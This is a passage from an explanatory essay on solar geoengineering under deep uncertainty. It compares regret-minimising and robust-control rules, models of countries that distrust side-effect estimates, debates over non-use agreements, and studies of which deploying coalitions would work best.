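| Smallest greatest regret | 58% | 0.54% | 2.54% | 50% |

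Even without probabilities, the planner must judge under every rule which cases are bad enough to worry about but plausible enough to include, and the last column shows how much that choice matters. Barnett, Brock and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy*, suggest checking robust control by working out the probabilities the opponent chooses and asking whether they are believable. Someone who finds a 73% chance of the higher damage absurd should raise $\kappa$.

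### Regret in trillions of dollars

Harding and colleagues put the cost of wrongly assuming a perfect match at $115 trillion and the cost of wrongly assuming a poor match at $95 trillion. Both costs are regrets in this sense. The mixed policy in the table is halfway between the other two, and its figures assume that regret grows with the square of the distance from the right policy.

| Policy | Regret if the match is perfect | Regret if the match is poor |
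|---|---|---|
| Assume a perfect match | 0 | $115 trillion |
| Assume a poor match | $95 trillion | 0 |
| Halfway between | $24 trillion | $29 trillion |

If only the first two policies are available, a planner who wants to minimize the greatest possible regret assumes a poor match, because the greatest regret is then 95 rather than 115. A planner who wants the worst outcome to be as good as possible does the same. If the probability of a perfect match is $p$, assuming a perfect match is better on average when $95p$ is greater than $115(1-p)$, which happens when $p$ is above about 55%.

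A modest correction to either of these very uncertain figures would reverse the regret ranking of the two extremes. The case for the mixed policy is much less sensitive to such corrections. The policy's greatest regret is $29 trillion, and on average it does better than both extremes whenever the chance of a perfect match is between about 29% and 78%.

That advantage depends on the assumption that regret rises with the square of the error. The assumption is reasonable near the best policy, where small errors cost little, but nobody has checked it across the whole range. If regret rose in proportion to the error instead, the halfway policy would have regrets of about $48 trillion and $58 trillion. It would still have the smallest maximum regret of the three policies, but its average regret could never be lower than that of the better extreme. A planner who can adjust the dose later has a further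 reason to start in the middle, since both of the large figures assume that the mistake is never corrected.

Rennels and colleagues applied the regret rule to emission cuts on a much larger scale. They built 100 model structures by combining published components for economic growth, the climate, the cost of cuts and the damage from warming. For each structure, they found the best path of emission cuts, averaging over the parameters that have accepted probabilities. They then tested each path in all 100 structures.

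The path that minimizes the maximum regret eliminates net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, nearly thirty years before the path that is best on average when the structures are weighted equally. Peak warming under the regret rule averages 2.2 °C and never exceeds 2.6 °C, whereas across all the paths and structures it averages 2.6 °C and reaches 5 °C.

The gap arises because emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much carbon causes four times as much regret on average as emitting the same amount too little, and fifteen times as much in the worst case. Most of the worst cases come from structures in which warming slows economic growth permanently, and economists disagree about whether it does. A rule that minimizes average regret also leads to zero emissions in 2050, so the result does not depend only on the worst case.

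Rennels and colleagues did not include solar geoengineering. A planner who could cool the planet quickly could limit the damage from emitting too much, so the regret from slow cuts should be smaller. The size of the reduction would depend on whether the structures included cases in which the cooling fails.

### Two countries that distrust their model of side effects

Manoussi, Xepapadeas and Emmerling (2018), in *Climate engineering under deep uncertainty*, applied robust control to solar geoengineering directly. Their model has two identical countries, each of which chooses its emissions $E$ and its injections $z$ over an endless future. Temperature follows

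$$\frac{dT}{dt}=\lambda(E_1+E_2)-\phi(z_1+z_2)-\delta T,$$

where $\lambda$ is the warming per tonne emitted, $\phi$ is the cooling per tonne injected and $\delta$ is the rate at which heat escapes. The harm per tonne of sulphur, $u$, changes over time:

$$du=\left[\eta(z_1+z_2)-mu+\sigma h\right]dt+\sigma\,dW.$$

More injection raises $u$, people and ecosystems gradually adapt at the rate $m$, and $dW$ adds random shocks of size $\sigma$. The term $h$ represents any error in the model, such as a wrong estimate of how long sulphur stays in the atmosphere or a failure to foresee that a harm is irreversible. An imaginary opponent chooses $h$ to hurt the country as much as possible, subject to a penalty of $\tfrac12\theta h^2$. A higher $\theta$ therefore means more confidence in the model of side effects.

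When both countries trust the model and cooperate, each injects 1.99 million tonnes of sulphur a year. If each considers only its own interest and ignores the harm that its emissions and injections do to the other, each injects 2.42 million tonnes and emits 31% more, and the world ends up about 0.9 °C warmer.

As distrust grows, both countries inject less, whether or not they cooperate. They also cut emissions more, because they expect less cooling from injections. Injections fall faster when the countries act separately, partly because they start from a higher level, so distrust brings the selfish outcome closer to the cooperative one. Policies hardly change until distrust is strong enough that $\theta$ falls below about 10.

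The directions of these effects are more reliable than their sizes. Manoussi and colleagues set side-effect damage so that 3.5 W/m² of cooling, which takes 7 million tonnes at their assumed efficiency, reduces output by 3%. Yet they report that when the two countries act separately and use fewer than 5 million tonnes between them, side effects reduce output by about 15%.

Robust control fails to identify a policy if $\theta$ is too low, because the imaginary opponent can then do unlimited harm whatever the planner does. Manoussi and colleagues put this breakdown point at 0.22 for countries acting separately and 0.11 for countries that cooperate. Cooperating countries face a single opponent and add their confidence together, so a very doubtful government can still find a robust policy by cooperating with a more confident one.

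Unequal confidence in the model changes the outcome most. When the countries act separately, the one that distrusts the model injects much less, and the confident one injects more to compensate. Their combined injections tend to be higher than if both had the same doubts. In an earlier version, *Climate Engineering under Deep Uncertainty and Heterogeneity* (Emmerling, Manoussi and Xepapadeas, 2016), only the confident country injects at all. The published article instead finds a large difference in doses. Both results imply that one government's caution does not restrain a more confident one, and may even encourage it to inject more.

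### When the climate model is in doubt

In Manoussi and colleagues' model, countries are uncertain about solar geoengineering but treat the rest of the model as certain. Uncertainty about the climate's response should have the opposite effect and favor more geoengineering, because the worst case is then a very sensitive climate, in which every means of limiting warming is worth more.

In the one-line model, a planner who follows the worst-case rule and is uncertain only about the side effects offsets 33%, as above. If only sensitivity is uncertain, with a worst case of 5 °C, the planner offsets 74%. If both are uncertain, the worst case combines a sensitivity of 5 °C with side effects at double the best guess, and the planner offsets 58%. So robust decision-making does not always mean less geoengineering.

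Studies of emission cuts support the idea that concern that a pessimistic climate model is right justifies more action, but they differ on how much more. Römer and colleagues put their 31 climate models into a version of DICE. The optimal date for eliminating emissions ranges from 2050 to 2120 across the individual models. A planner who weights the models equally and maximizes expected welfare eliminates emissions in 2075. With a strong concern for robustness, the planner eliminates them in 2060, and cuts in 2020 are over 10% larger. When the reference belief gives more weight to models that fit past temperatures, the hottest models have little weight from the start, and concern for robustness has much less effect.

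Barnett and colleagues found a much smaller role for the climate model. Their planner chooses emissions and invests in research that might produce a fully clean energy technology. The planner can distrust the climate's response, the damage from warming, the productivity of capital and the chance that the research succeeds, separately or together. The table gives emissions in the first period.

| What the planner distrusts | Emissions with moderate distrust (billion tonnes of carbon a year) | Emissions with strong distrust |
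|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.32 | 9.32 |
| Climate models only | 9.31 | 9.31 |
| Damage from warming only | 9.29 | 9.27 |
| Research only | 9.09 | 8.79 |
| All four | 9.01 | 8.48 |

In Barnett and colleagues' analysis, which uses 144 climate models, distrust of the models barely matters because even strong distrust raises the average warming for a given quantity of emissions by only about 5%. Their planner can also change course at any time, while Römer and colleagues' planner commits to a single path in advance, which gives an unexpectedly hot climate more time to do harm.

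Most of the reduction in emissions comes from doubt about the research. The same doubt raises investment in the research from 0.6% of output to 1.2% with moderate doubt and 2.2% with strong doubt. A planner who fears a late breakthrough finds the research less attractive as an investment, but also gains more from a success, which would end the exposure to uncertain damage. When doubt is stronger still, the first effect outweighs the second and investment falls.

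The same reasoning could justify more research on solar geoengineering even if the planner doubts that it will work, but the case is weaker. A clean energy technology would stop carbon dioxide emissions from production, whereas injections would leave the gas in the air and add new uncertainties. Neither Barnett and colleagues nor Römer and colleagues included solar geoengineering in their models.

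### Harm from acting and harm from not acting

Deep uncertainty affects a warmer world as well as a cooled one, and some economists think the debate treats the two unequally. In *The Implications of Uncertainty and Ignorance for Solar Geoengineering*, Zeckhauser and Wagner distinguish risk, where people know the probabilities, as with dice; uncertainty, where they know what might happen but not how likely it is; and ignorance, where they do not even know the possibilities. As an example, they cite a 2018 study of how volcanic haze affects crops, which appeared a quarter of a century after Mount Pinatubo erupted and may still have missed important effects.

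Many people respond to ignorance with the precautionary principle, which Zeckhauser and Wagner sum up as "do not proceed". They argue that this gives too much weight to errors of commission, where acting does harm, and too little to errors of omission, where failing to act does. Suppose a patient with cancer can join a trial of a treatment that adds 4 percentage points to the risk of dying from treatment, but raises the chance of long-term survival by 6 or 10 points. A patient who wants the best chance of long-term survival should join. Doctors often advise against it, because people blame them more for a death they caused than for one they failed to prevent. Politicians and officials have the same incentive.

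Zeckhauser and Wagner therefore want governments to weigh the dangers of solar geoengineering equally with the dangers of unchecked warming. For now, they recommend research, followed by experiments unless the research turns up a serious warning.

The weights affect the decision. In the example with Harding and colleagues' figures, if a planner counts the regret from trusting the cooling too much twice as heavily as the regret from trusting it too little, the chance of a perfect match must be above 71%, instead of 55%, before the planner assumes one. However, the loss from over-confidence is mostly climate damage after too few emission cuts, and it is hard to say whether that harm comes from an act or an omission.

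Another of their claims, from a model under development, is less convincing. They report that greater uncertainty about the harm from solar geoengineering makes it more attractive, partly because this uncertainty is closely correlated with uncertainty about climate change. In the one-line model, the correlation does not affect the choice of a planner who minimizes expected loss and must choose before learning anything. A planner who can learn first gains from uncertainty about side effects. But if side effects and climate damage rise and fall in proportion, the best share never changes, so learning has no value. The benefit they describe therefore more likely comes from testing, which their model includes, than from the correlation.

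Those who would bar deployment reply that the two kinds of harm are morally different. The cancer patient agrees to the trial and bears its risk, whereas a government that starts injections may change rainfall for people who never agreed to it. The harms would also be of a new kind, and someone would have chosen to cause them. On this view, a government may not impose a drought on one country to spare another a heatwave, even if doing so reduces the total harm.

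In 2022 a group of scholars led by the political scientist Frank Biermann turned this position into a proposal for an international non-use agreement. Governments that joined would agree not to fund the technology's development, grant patents on it, or deploy it. They would also ban outdoor experiments and oppose its adoption as a policy option in international bodies. The group's main arguments were that nobody can fully know the risks in advance, that the prospect of a remedy could weaken emission cuts, and that no existing institution could control the technology fairly.

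Möller and Young (2026), in *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering*, give reasons to take the last point seriously. Models of ideal deployment assume that countries cooperate for at least a hundred years, which few international institutions have managed. A government could instead use the technology as an instrument of power, by threatening to deploy or withhold it, for instance. They also warn that research into how badly deployment could go might help a hostile government design a harmful deployment. In 1974 the Soviet Union proposed a ban on hostile environmental modification that would have covered solar geoengineering, but the United States insisted on weaker wording. Most lawyers do not regard the resulting treaty as an obstacle to solar geoengineering.

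The difference between causing harm and allowing it is a fair reason to demand more evidence before a government imposes a risk on others. It is a weaker reason to do nothing, because people also cause the warming, and many of those it harms never agreed to it either. A ban on experiments would also leave in place some of the uncertainty used to justify the ban.

The argument about control is stronger, but it does not clearly favour non-use. An agreement binds only the governments that join, and the doubtful governments would probably be the ones to join. In Manoussi and colleagues' model, a confident country injects more when its neighbour injects less. A non-use agreement would therefore help most if it included every government able to deploy, or if its members penalised outsiders that deployed.

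### When the keenest government decides

All the rules so far are for a single decision-maker. When countries decide separately, emission cuts suffer from free riding, in which each country leaves the expense to others. Cheap injections instead risk Weitzman's free-driver problem, in which the country that wants the most cooling sets the dose, because other countries can add cooling but cannot easily remove it.

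Differences in belief are enough to make one government deploy too much, even if every government has the same interests. Suppose that five governments could deploy, and that each has an even chance of concluding from its own research that injections are harmless. If their conclusions are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one government concludes this and offsets all the forcing. If the side effects actually match the best guess, the world then loses 3% of output, twice the loss at the best dose. The true chance would be lower, because governments read much of the same science and their errors would not be fully independent. Improving the average estimate would not remove the danger, because it comes from the most optimistic one.

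Weitzman's 2015 paper proposed that countries should vote on deployment by supermajority, according to a summary by Finus and Furini (2022). A simple case shows why the required majority might be larger than half. Suppose that each country loses $c_o$ for every W/m² of cooling above its ideal and $c_u$ for every W/m² below it. Adding a little more cooling reduces the total loss only if the share of countries in favour exceeds

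$$\frac{c_o}{c_o+c_u}.$$

The threshold is two-thirds of the votes if too much cooling is twice as harmful as too little, and half if the two are equally harmful. With Harding and colleagues' $115 trillion and $95 trillion as the two costs, the formula gives 55%, which is also the probability threshold for the single planner. The vote would work only if governments accepted the result when they lost, and a government that feared for its harvests might not.

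Another possibility is to pay the country that wants the most geoengineering to do less. In *Governing Climate Geoengineering*, Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues tested such payments in a laboratory game where participants preferred different amounts of geoengineering. In theory the payments could have eliminated the excess geoengineering, but they had only a modest effect, especially when the game had more than two sides.

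Ricke, Caldeira and Moreno-Cruz (2013), in *Strategic incentives for climate geoengineering coalitions to exclude broad participation*, think one small actor probably could not sustain a programme that harmed much of the world, because the powers it harmed would intervene. In their model, outsiders want to join the group that sets the dose because only members can influence it. Finus and Furini object that the model assumes away the free-driver problem by forbidding non-members from deploying.

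Coalitions of a few powerful countries are therefore more realistic than either a world government or a lone rogue. Andreoni, Chiani and colleagues simulated such coalitions in *Identifying stable and effective solar geoengineering coalitions*, using a climate-economy model of 155 countries and a fast approximation of how injections at different latitudes change local temperature and rainfall. Each coalition has at most four members, drawn from the largest economies and populations, and includes at least one of the United States, China, India and Brazil. More than 438,000 coalitions fit this description, and the preliminary results cover a sample of 1,833 scenarios.

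Andreoni and colleagues varied the climate's response, countries' economic preferences and the rules for where a coalition may inject, instead of looking for the best dose under a single belief. The features of a coalition that best explained the loss of world output in 2100 were which major powers belonged to it and the average latitude of its population. Coalitions centred between the equator and 15° north did best, and kept losses no higher than in a world where emission cuts hold warming to 1.5 °C. Those with two or more major powers also tended to do well, except when the pair was the United States and China.

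Andreoni (2025), in *Identifying characteristics of effective geoengineering coalitions*, explains that a coalition of northern countries tends to inject only in the northern hemisphere, which cools the north more and increases rainfall in the southern tropics. A southern coalition does the reverse, and either choice causes large damage in the opposite hemisphere. The risk is much lower if a rule forces every coalition to inject symmetrically, because coalitions can then differ only in the amount they inject.

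Such a rule is attractive under deep uncertainty because it reduces the harm whichever group of countries ends up in control. But it would not stop a coalition from injecting too much, and somebody would have to enforce it. Andreoni and colleagues' coalitions also have a monopoly on deployment, so Finus and Furini's objection applies to them too. A planned test would let the major powers leave a coalition and inject alone, and Andreoni expects it to show that the coalitions with the best results are not the most stable.
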